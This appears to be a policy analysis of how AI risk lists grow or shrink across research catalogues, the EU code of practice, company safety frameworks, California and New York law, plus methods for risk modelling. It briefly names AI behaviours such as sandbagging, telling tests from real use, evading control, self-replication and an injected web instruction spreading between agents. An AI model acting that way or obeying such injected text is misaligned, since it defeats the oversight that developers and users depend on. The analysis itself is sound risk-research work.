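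The habit of adding rather than removing varies in strength (*People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, 2024), and its cause is unsettled. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies* (2026) reviews several possible causes, including that people associate "more" with "better", get more recognition for additions, and are reluctant to lose what already exists.

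We can only guess how far any of this applies to AI risk lists. Removing pieces was clearly the better solution for the Lego builders, whereas deleting a real danger from a list could be a serious mistake. The habit should matter most for people who revise lists, such as reviewers, workshop participants and editors of new editions, because an author starting with a blank page has nothing to delete. *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (Fischer, Winter and colleagues, 2021) includes text editing, which is fairly close to what these people do, among the tasks in which Adams and colleagues found a preference for adding.

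An editor could easily test whether reviewers leave entries in because they overlook possible cuts. The editor would send all reviewers the usual request for comments, but also ask half of them which entries to cut or merge. If that half proposed many more cuts, and the other reviewers agreed once they saw them, overlooking cuts would be a large part of the problem. If the other reviewers rejected the cuts, the explanation would be that reviewers want a long list.

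### No finding counts against an entry

Even an editor who wants to shorten the list would have trouble justifying a removal. The most obvious reason, that the harm has never happened, is weak evidence after only a few years, as with Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Safeguards weaken this evidence further, because they may be why the harm hasn't happened.

Suppose an analyst gives even odds that some mechanism is real. If it is real, it would cause a catastrophe with probability $p$ each year in the absence of safeguards, and safeguards block a share $b$ of those catastrophes. After $T$ quiet years, the analyst should multiply the odds that the mechanism is real by

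$$\left(1 - p(1 - b)\right)^T$$

With $p$ at 20%, no safeguards and five quiet years, the factor is 0.33, and the probability that the mechanism is real falls from 50% to 25%. If safeguards block 90% of the catastrophes, the factor is 0.90 and the probability falls only to 47%. The quiet years look the same in both cases, so an editor who deletes the entry because nothing has happened may be removing the reason for safeguards that prevented a catastrophe.

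Safety measures can make a quiet period misleading. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises.

Vague entries are also hard to remove. A typical entry gives no condition under which its author would drop it, and for some entries it is hard to imagine one. For example, developers have published "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion" as risks of their own AI models, and no test will ever show that a model doesn't make mistakes.

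Entries with a mechanism are easier to remove, because evidence can show that one of the steps fails. For example, the entry for the earlier chain from a phishing message to a blackout could include a commitment to retire it if independent testers, using the model without safeguards, find that the model gives attackers no advantage at any step. The entry could also list what would bring it back, such as the release of a more capable model. Entries should be retired rather than deleted, so that readers can still see why they were removed and check whether the reason still holds.

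An editor can merge duplicate descriptions of the same mechanism without any evidence about whether the risk is real. The MIT team has set aside 87 entries, none of them because the risk turned out to be unfounded.

### Developers' warnings and reported incidents

It is unclear whether lists follow the evidence at all. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Pooja Rao and colleagues, compares researchers' entries with risks described by developers and harms reported in the news. The researchers' entries came from the MIT repository, and the harms came from 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. The developers' descriptions came from model cards, the short documents that accompany AI models. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 cards, dated July 2024 or earlier, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

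Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and 52,983 of these kept the blank template. Exact duplicates made up 96% of all the risk sections. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt someone else's model often reuse its risk section. Such copying repeats an entry without anyone deciding that it still applies, so a warning could outlast the fault it describes.

After removing duplicates, the team had 2,672 cards. A language model extracted the risks from them, and two researchers merged similar ones by hand, which left 2,863 risks. Many still overlapped but used different words or levels of detail. One developer might warn that a model does badly on unfamiliar data, another that it does badly on a particular dialect, and a third that it struggles to recognise fear in a face.

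For the comparison itself, the team went back to all 37,401 mentions of risks on the cards, including repeats, and sorted them into the MIT repository's seven domains. Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44%) and about system safety, failures and limitations (37%). These two domains made up 27% and 24% of the incidents. The other five looked like this:

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Reported incidents |
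|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts have a blind spot for misuse and misinformation. Part of this gap may arise because a language model classified the incidents, while the MIT team classified the researchers' entries by hand. When Rao and colleagues tested their model on the MIT entries, it matched the hand labels 83% of the time. It put 32 entries under misuse and 26 under misinformation that the MIT team had filed elsewhere, each about 3% of the 967 entries. If the model also put extra incidents under misuse at the same rate, the five-point gap for misuse could be much smaller. The evidence is stronger for fraud, scams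 and targeted manipulation, which make up 15% of the incidents but only 5% of the entries in the April 2025 edition of *The AI risk repository*.

News reports are an imperfect measure of harm. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. A scam with a named victim is much easier to report than a gradual loss of bargaining power among office workers, which no single incident would capture.

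When incidents outnumber researchers' entries, as with fraud, the team calls for more attention to the risk. When entries outnumber incidents, as with socioeconomic harm, it calls the researchers "forward-looking" because such harms take longer to appear. When developers mention a risk more often than it occurs, the team still considers their concern justified because the harm is common. Each interpretation is sensible on its own, but together they mean that a gap between entries and incidents can justify adding entries but never removing them.

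### When the systems themselves change

The most generous explanation for growing lists is that there are more risks to list. The language models of 2021 mostly wrote text. By 2026, AI systems also produce video and speech, operate computers and work in teams, and people use them for jobs that few people writing early lists had in mind. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out capabilities still several years away, so someone had to add them later. On this view, a list that stopped growing in 2021 would now leave out serious risks.

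The model cards provide some support. Rao and colleagues compared their catalogue with one built from cards published up to October 2022. The share of risks involving malicious use had risen fourfold, to 4%, and the share involving privacy and security had risen sixfold, to 3%. They think the likely cause is the spread of multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. The card for one model that makes videos from text includes a warning that the model "outputs realistic faces". Criminals have since used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

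But the 2022 catalogue contained only 474 risks. The fourfold rise in malicious use, to 4%, started from about five risks, and the sixfold rise in privacy and security, to 3%, started from two or three. With numbers this small, a few unusual cards could have produced much of the change. Most of the other domains kept about the same share over the two years.

New abilities can explain why authors add entries to risk lists, but not why they remove so few, because technical change should also make some entries obsolete. One developer's model card warns of trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The warning remains correct for that model, which people may still be using, but it would be years out of date as a statement about AI in general. If lists simply followed the technology, authors would remove entries like this as they added others.

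It is unclear how many of the additions reflect new mechanisms. The MIT team needed only one new subdomain for the 948 entries it added after its first edition, but the existing subdomains are broad enough to cover new mechanisms.

### Telling a new risk from a new description

To tell the difference, an editor could write out the mechanisms behind the proposed entry and the most similar existing entry, then check whether a safeguard that stopped the older mechanism would also stop the new one. The same test separated gradual disempowerment from power-seeking. The editor could also try to name and date a change in AI systems or their use that made the new mechanism possible.

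| | A datable change made it possible | No recent change was needed |
|---|---|---|
| **The older safeguard would not stop it** | New risk | Old risk that earlier authors missed |
| **The older safeguard would stop it** | Old risk whose probability has changed | New description of an old risk |

The editor should add a new entry only for cases in the top row, and revise the existing entry for those in the bottom row. The deepfake scams belong at the bottom left. Video models made them possible, but a bank that checks every unusual payment through a second channel would stop them along with older kinds of impersonation. The fraud has become cheaper and more convincing, which greatly affects its probability.

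The safeguard in the first question has to be one that somebody could build. A safeguard as broad as "nobody ever misuses AI" would stop half the entries on any list, while one as narrow as "block this exact message" would stop almost nothing. Two editors could choose different safeguards and reach different answers, so they should write down their choices before comparing results. If several people applied the test to a random sample of the 948 later entries, the share in each cell would roughly measure how much of the growth comes from technical change.

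The one subdomain that the MIT team added covers a mixture of multi-agent risks. *The AI risk repository* lists collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses among them.

Collusion passes the first question. Two shops might use pricing agents that do exactly what their owners want, which is to maximise profit. Each agent learns that the other responds to price cuts with cuts of its own, so both settle on high prices. Making each agent more obedient would not help the customers. Cascading failures pass for a similar reason, since each system can behave sensibly on its own while their reactions to one another escalate.

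Neither collusion nor cascades required language models. In May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped turn a large sale of futures into a brief stock market crash. DeepMind's 2022 review also included two threat models based on harmful interaction between systems. So both belong mostly at the top right, as old risks that had been overlooked in most AI risk lists. The spread of AI agents has since made them relevant in many places besides financial markets.

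At least one of the security weaknesses doesn't pass. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and one agent obeys it and passes it on to others. If engineers could make every agent ignore such instructions, the attack would fail at the first step. The attack fits in the subdomain the repository already had for attacks on AI systems, and its spread through many agents makes an old risk larger. A single subdomain for everything "multi-agent" hides these differences because it groups risks by setting.

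The welfare of AI systems is another late addition, and very few lists include it. The concern is that some AI systems might be sentient and that people might mistreat them. Safeguards that protect people would not prevent this harm, because it would fall on the systems themselves. Perfect obedience might make it worse, since an obedient system would put up with any treatment. The entry clearly passes the first question.

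Nobody yet knows which AI systems, if any, can suffer. If only very advanced systems can, technical change has created the risk or will create it. If much simpler systems already could, earlier authors missed the risk. If no AI system ever can, the entry on AI suffering should be removed, but an editor would need a reliable test for sentience to justify removing it, and nobody has one.

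## Where lists become short: rules, company policies and official reports

Some risk lists get shorter. The European Union's code for the most capable AI models specifies four risks, a Californian law lists three, and the safety policies of the largest developers mostly cover two to five. These lists are the main evidence against the idea that risk lists only grow, because companies have to act on them.

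### Six risks become four in Brussels

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. A code of practice explains the duties in more detail, and companies can either sign it to help show that they comply or show this another way. Thirteen independent experts chaired the drafting and published three drafts for comment before the final text of July 2025.

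The first draft of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The final version (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four.

| Risk | Nov 2024 | Dec 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Required | Required | Required | Required |
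| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Weaker tier | Weaker tier |

The list shrank from six items to four because automated AI research was merged into another item and discrimination was demoted from the list.

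The weaker tier changed too. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024), companies would "commit to considering" further risks such as privacy violations and child sexual abuse material. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced this to "potential consideration". The drafters explained that they had focused the required list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets would deal with them better.

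Samwald and colleagues then partly reversed this. In the final text, the weaker tier includes public mental health and the concentration of power, and companies must draw on that tier when they compile their own list of possible risks. If a company finds that one of these risks meets all three parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk, it must treat that risk like the required four, which are included automatically.

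Each systemic risk on the list creates a lot of work. A company must write scenarios for it, test the model, work out how the harm could come about, estimate the risk and keep monitoring it after the model's release. The code gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, and in most cases independent evaluators must also test the model.

While the required list was shrinking, the same document's list of sources of systemic risk grew from 29 items in the second draft to 35 in the third and 37 in the final text. These sources include a model's ability to evade oversight and a lack of security around the model. Some of the growth came only from splitting items, as when "misalignment with human intent and values" became two. One of the last additions was capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights, so the people who wanted those rights on the required list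 got an entry, but on a list that creates much less work.

### Too short for some, too long for others

The March 2025 draft drew protests from civil society and from politicians who had negotiated the AI Act. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argued that the drafters had read the law too narrowly. A model already has to cross a threshold to count as carrying systemic risk. The draft also required each risk to come specifically from the model's advanced capabilities. CDT thought a model's reach should matter too, because many products are built on one model and can inherit its faults.

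CDT also argued that discrimination does come from advanced capabilities. It cited research on African-American English which found that larger models could understand the dialect better but still be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that result holds generally, discrimination meets even the drafters' narrow test. CDT overstated its case when it complained that the draft left out environmental risk altogether, because the draft included the environment in the weaker tier.

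*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter whose signatories included the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected that companies would now select risks instead of investigating them. The Italian news agency ANSA (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament had accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law. These members had negotiated the law, so their account of its intended scope deserves some weight, but a court would look first at the wording. That wording supports both sides, since it mentions fundamental rights but also requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities.

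Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download, took the opposite view in *EU AI Act* (2025). It considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four risks and the kind that developers can measure and reduce. The company wanted the other three moved to the weaker tier, at least until the code's next review. It argued that without an agreed way to test for loss of control, a small developer can't prove that it has been careful, and a rich one can produce results only loosely related to the danger.

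That is a good argument against requiring tests that nobody knows how to run, but part of the evidence behind it is out of date. Hugging Face relied on a study which found that current language models posed no immediate biological risk. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, later in 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes loss of control harder to test for but also less speculative.

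The drafters accepted neither side's main demand. They left discrimination off the required list and kept the three risks that Hugging Face disputed. Even so, two of the critics in Parliament welcomed the final text as a "compromise", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

### What the companies put in their own policies

Most large developers have a safety framework, a policy that commits them to test new models for certain dangers and to add safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. By the end of 2025, four of the best-known frameworks had thresholds in these domains:

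| Company | Domains with thresholds | Main changes since the start of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | Replaced its threshold for models that copy themselves and survive on their own |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Dropped persuasion; narrowed autonomy to self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; misalignment | Added manipulation and misalignment; dropped general autonomy |
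| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | None after the first version in February 2025 |

Microsoft and Amazon had similar lists that each included CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomy. Anthropic also monitored the risk of cyberattacks but set no formal threshold for it.

OpenAI's list changed much as the EU's did. Its 2023 framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The April 2025 version tracked three and added a looser tier of five "research categories", which included nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy and sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance on tests). OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its other policies. The EU's drafters gave a similar reason for demoting discrimination.

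Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025, two months after the EU made it one of the four required risks. Google had signed the code, so it may have been preparing to comply, or it may have disagreed with OpenAI about the danger.

These frameworks are short partly because few companies have promised to look for other risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category is therefore largely missing from these lists. Its absence makes a short list much more dangerous, because a company that tests only for weapons and cyberattacks will find only those risks, however good its tests are.

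### Fifty deaths in California, a hundred in New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

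- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to be caused either by a CBRN weapon or by a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

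The two states' lists became more alike because one copied the other. This helps companies that have to obey both, but it is not independent evidence that the list is right. The word "catastrophic" has also come to cover smaller harms. Koessler and Schuett used it for several million deaths, while in California it applies from 51 people dead or seriously hurt.

The requirement of a single incident excludes many harms. A thousand separate frauds that cost $2 million each would not count, although together they would do twice the damage California requires. Gradual disempowerment would not count either, because it involves no incident.

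### The International AI Safety Report gets narrower

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had sections on 13 risks, and the February 2026 edition has sections on eight. The 2026 edition dropped six risks: bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, the concentration of the AI market, and the gap between countries in AI research. It added one, the risk to human autonomy. The other seven are criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs.

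Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation" to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to complement other work, including a new United Nations scientific panel, and to focus on the areas of greatest uncertainty. They don't suggest that the omitted risks have become smaller.

This is a counterexample to the claim that consultation lengthens lists. The EU code is another, at least for its required list. Its drafters received 427 submissions before they began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, yet the required list shrank from six items to four. Consultation did lengthen the list at Berkeley, but that list was advisory, so companies could ignore it.

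### When an entry costs something

One hypothesis that would explain many of these cases is that lists shrink when each item creates a duty and grow when items are free. In the earlier model of blame, an official adds a risk if its probability times the blame for omitting it exceeds the trouble of adding a line, or $p \times B > c$. A duty adds another term. Let $d$ be the cost of the duty to the companies that must carry it out, and $w$ the weight that the official gives to their objections:

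$$p \times B > c + w \times d$$

Suppose again that the blame is a thousand times as bad as the trouble of adding a line, so the official includes an entry without a duty whenever $p$ is above 0.1%. If the duty is 200 times as much trouble for companies as adding the line is for the official, and the official gives their objections a weight of one half, $p$ has to exceed 10.1%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a duty can have a large effect on the list only if the people who bear it have some influence over the author.

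When $w$ is near zero, the list can be long even though every entry binds somebody. The AIR 2024 taxonomy, for example, is long and draws partly on company policies. When a company bans another use of its model, the duty falls mostly on its customers, who have little say in the wording.

| List | What an item requires | Change |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, required risks | Scenarios, tests, monitoring | 6 to 4 |
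| EU code, sources of risk | Consideration | 29 to 37 |
| OpenAI, tracked categories | Tests and safeguards | 4 to 3 |
| OpenAI, research categories | Further research | 0 to 5 |
| Google DeepMind, domains | Tests and safeguards | 4 to 5 |
| International AI Safety Report | Nothing from readers | 13 to 8 |
| MIT repository | Nothing | 777 to 1,725 |

The best support comes from the first four rows. In both documents, the same people revised a strict list and a loose list at the same time, and the strict one shrank while the loose one grew. General changes in politics or technology can't easily explain that, because they would have affected both lists. However, the people revising them may simply have been sorting risks by importance.

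Google DeepMind is a mild exception. The International AI Safety Report is a more serious one, since it makes no policy recommendations and still dropped five risks. The hypothesis could still hold if the work of producing the report counts as a duty. The 2026 edition spends about six pages on each risk, and experts from over 30 countries and international organisations review those pages. This explanation is plausible, but if any effort counts as a duty, almost any short list will fit the hypothesis.

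SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also fits the hypothesis poorly. It would have imposed heavier duties than SB 53, yet its list of critical harms was slightly longer, with four entries, the last a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity. A defender could reply that the bill with the longer list is the one that failed, though the governor had other reasons for the veto.

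### Lobbying, law and measurement

Critics of the EU code had a simpler explanation, that companies got what they wanted. *Civil society's urgent warning* describes the chairs as under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the change. Companies did have leverage, since signing was optional and Meta eventually refused.

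Lobbying and duties are not really rival explanations, because companies lobby against items that cost them money. The open question is why the drafters demoted discrimination and kept the other risks. Loud objections alone don't explain it, because Hugging Face asked the drafters to demote three risks and they demoted none of those. The amount of extra work each risk would create for companies explains it better. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, the chairs defended the draft as building on frameworks that "many companies are already using". Those frameworks covered weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomy, but only one made a serious attempt to address human rights. Requiring companies to assess the first three risks therefore added little work, while requiring them to assess discrimination would have meant new work for almost all of them. Manipulation fits this explanation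 less well, because it stayed on the list even though only some companies tested for it. The evidence is thin in any case, since the drafters demoted only one item.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk was the same in December 2024, when discrimination was on the required list, as in March 2025, when it was not. The drafters had changed their interpretation of it. They argued that the law required them to change the list, and they may be right. They could have been responding to pressure, or they could have had time to read the definition more carefully. They had warned that the second draft was rushed and that significant updates would probably follow.

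Measurability may have influenced the list, but it can't account for all of it. In the second draft, the drafters favoured risks that developers could assess and that someone had already shown how to assess. By that standard, they should have kept discrimination and dropped loss of control, because researchers have measured bias in language models for years but still disagree about how to test for loss of control. However, the drafters specified that the model's developer must be able to assess the risk, and discrimination often becomes visible only in a finished product, such as a tool for screening job applicants.

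The losing groups did take part in the drafting, which involved hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society. But the companies had a higher $w$ in the formula, because a developer that dislikes the code can decline to sign it, while a charity can only write a letter.

The hypothesis holds in a weaker form. When some of the risks on a list carry duties, that part of the list gets shorter if the people who must fulfill the duties can influence whoever writes it. The other risks usually move to a tier with looser requirements instead of disappearing, so the document may still mention as many risks as before.

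### One heading, several mechanisms

The short lists agree with each other more than the long ones do. Weapons, cyberattacks and some form of AI acting outside human control appear in the EU code, SB 53 and most of the company frameworks. This convergence on topics counts against the broadest form of the claim that lists don't converge.

These documents did not reach their agreement entirely independently. The EU's drafters deliberately favoured risks that major international documents already recognised, and they pointed to the companies' frameworks as a model. At least five of the code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs also contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report or reviewed it. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, chaired both the report and one of the code's working groups. If one of these documents misses something important, the others probably miss it too.

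The blackout described in the first section is a good test of whether the EU code and SB 53 also agree on mechanisms. Under the EU code, this AI-assisted attack on an electricity supplier clearly counts as cyber offence, which includes making attacks easier for criminals. Under SB 53 it probably isn't a catastrophic risk, however many people die, because humans directed the attack and the law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Both lists include cyberattacks, but a company that tested for only one kind could miss the other.

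Definitions of "loss of control" vary just as much. Samwald and colleagues define it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and name eight possible causes, from deception to self-replication. OpenAI's nearest tracked category is self-improvement, which is only one of those causes. Under SB 53, the model has to evade control and also contribute to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage in one incident. A model that copied itself to an outside server and did nothing further would count as a loss of control in the EU, but only as a possible step towards a catastrophe in California.

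The EU code requires companies to describe mechanisms by writing scenarios for each systemic risk and modelling the pathways by which it could materialise. But each company decides which pathways to model, how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. The code also requires state-of-the-art methods, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. Two companies could therefore comply while describing entirely different ways to lose control of a model.

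A short list may still be progress, even if it begins as an agreement on topics only, because it concentrates the effort needed to find out whether people agree on anything more. A company that has to write down a pathway gives a regulator something specific to dispute, and if several companies submit pathways for the same four risks, the EU's AI Office can compare them. Requiring companies to cover 40 risks would probably have produced a thin scenario for each.

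### The harms that are already here

The most serious objection to short lists is that they neglect people whom AI is harming now. Discrimination and toxicity was the largest domain among the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified, yet discrimination is the only risk removed from the EU's required list. Bias also disappeared from the International AI Safety Report. The code's third draft named large-scale fraud as a form of harmful manipulation, but the final definition doesn't mention it.

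The charge is too broad if it means short lists contain only speculative dangers. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and Bengio and colleagues kept scams and non-consensual intimate images in the 2026 report. Incident counts are also a poor measure of severity. A single engineered pandemic could do more harm than all the incidents in the database, and nobody could undo it.

Defenders of short lists mainly reply that others are dealing with the remaining risks. Bengio and colleagues point to the United Nations panel, and the EU's drafters point to other laws. This division of labour is reasonable if those laws apply, but CDT went through each one to show where they don't. The risk assessments in the EU's platform law cover only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The digital markets law leaves out some AI developers because it applies only to designated "gatekeepers",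 and it requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The AI Act's own rules on discrimination mostly bind those who build or use finished systems, not those who develop the underlying model.

Suppose a small firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of a large company's model, and the model gives lower ratings to applicants who write in a certain dialect. The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so discrimination is on the list of risks that the small firm has to manage. But as CDT reads the Act, this duty covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing information, and the firm can't retrain the model. The large company can, but discrimination isn't on the list of risks that the code requires it to assess unless the company decides that the risk is systemic.

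Making discrimination a fifth required risk would close this gap, but it would require a full set of scenarios, tests and monitoring for every advanced model. A less demanding rule might solve much of the problem. Under the third draft, developers had to document how they looked for biases in their training data, but they didn't have to share this with the firms that build on their models. If they had to share those records and the results of any bias tests, the small firm would at least know about the dialect problem before it chose the model.

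## How a threat model is built, and where it fails

The EU code requires companies to model how each systemic risk could come about, but lets them choose the method. Nuclear engineers developed methods for this half a century ago, and in 2025 several teams adapted them to AI. An analyst describes the sequence of steps that leads to a harm and, in the more ambitious methods, estimates how often that sequence would occur and how much damage it would do.

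### Backwards from the harm, forwards from the hazard

A fault tree starts from the harm. For the blackout in the first section, the analyst writes "a large region loses power for days" at the top and asks what would have to happen first. The attackers must reach the systems that control the supply, disrupt them, and do more damage than the operators can contain in time. An AND gate joins these conditions because the blackout requires all three. An OR gate sits below "reach the control systems" because phishing an employee, paying an insider or exploiting a software flaw would each be enough. If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting the flaw works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, a group that tries both gets in with a probability of $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8$, or 44%.

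An event tree runs the other way, starting from an initiating event such as an employee opening a phishing message. It is better at revealing other harms that could follow from the same event. For example, attackers who never get out of the office network could still steal customer records.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. Jackson and colleagues warn that such methods assume engineers can say in advance how a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for pumps and valves, but people can use a language model for almost anything, and its wrong answers often look correct.

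Chin's pathway modelling keeps the chain of events but leaves out the probabilities. For each of six catastrophic risks, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one scenario that connects them. In the biological flowchart, a developer releases an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious user designs, produces and releases a pathogen with its help. The developer can limit the tool's abilities at the start of this chain, and health authorities can limit the outbreak at the end.

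The flowcharts also show how much less anyone knows about some mechanisms than others. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, the steps are fairly specific, and Chin can point to precedents: the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the Stuxnet worm, which reportedly wrecked 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. For a sudden loss of control, Chin had to take the pathway from a work of fiction, because people who write about this risk rarely describe the physical steps. The flowchart for geopolitical conflict explains no more than an entry on a risk list would, since its hazard is a "destabilized geopolitical environment" and its event is "could be triggered by any event".

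Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI system or many are involved, on the reasoning that risks with similar profiles may respond to similar broad measures. But cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction match on six of the seven dimensions, even though the steps from a cyberattack to a blackout have little in common with the steps from a biological weapon to an epidemic. The profiles can suggest a type of safeguard, such as checking who a company's customers are, but not at which step to apply it.

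In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method of combining trees and probabilities, for AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the assessor starts from the AI system instead of a chosen scenario and works through a taxonomy of its "aspects". These fall under four headings: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (roughly, what its tools and permissions let it do) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor considers what harm the system could cause by doing something well and by doing it badly, then traces paths from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system.

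Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, report the formula that Wisakanto's team suggests for likelihood:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

The assessor places the answer in a broad band that covers orders of magnitude, since a precise figure would be misleading when nobody has data. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, find the method systematic but "potentially overwhelming" in the number of scenarios it produces. Their own method starts with a few scenarios and tries to quantify every step.

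### An invented attack worth $40 million a year

SaferAI's method splits the risk of misuse into four factors: the number of actors who attempt an attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying them gives the expected loss per year.

Suppose that 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. A successful attack costs the victim $10 million. The expected loss is then

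$$20 \times 5 \times (0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2) \times \$10\text{ million} = \$40\text{ million}$$

Of the 100 attempts, four succeed in an average year. The breakdown shows how much worse AI could make things at each point:

| Change | Expected loss per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | |
| The 0.5 step always succeeds | $80 million | 2 times |
| The 0.4 step always succeeds | $100 million | 2.5 times |
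| The 0.2 step always succeeds | $200 million | 5 times |
| The number of groups doubles | $80 million | 2 times |

AI has the most room to raise the risk at the hardest step, because that step currently stops most of the attacks that reach it. Making the step easier could raise the risk at most fivefold, and a language model may not help at all if the step is hard because it requires a physical key. The number of groups and the number of attempts have no such limit, so AI that made attacks cheap enough for 200 groups would raise the loss tenfold without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

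Small improvements also compound across steps. If AI raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the expected loss more than doubles, to $90 million, even though no step becomes more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

Analysts can also find bottlenecks by measuring the resources each step takes instead of its probability of success. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that did this, drawing on more than 12,000 real incidents. The study counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources needed for the whole attack, then measured how much AI reduced that amount. A step that nearly always succeeds but takes three months of skilled work would stand out in that analysis and look unimportant in the table above. SaferAI's method can account for such a step only indirectly, through the number of attempts each group can make.

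### Six steps at SaferAI

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. In cybersecurity, they combine three existing lists: a five-level scale of attackers, from hobbyists to the most capable states; official lists of critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain; and a list of attack methods from Rodriguez and colleagues. From the resulting 560 combinations, they discard implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favour those that have often happened or in which AI seems likely to help. Their companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.

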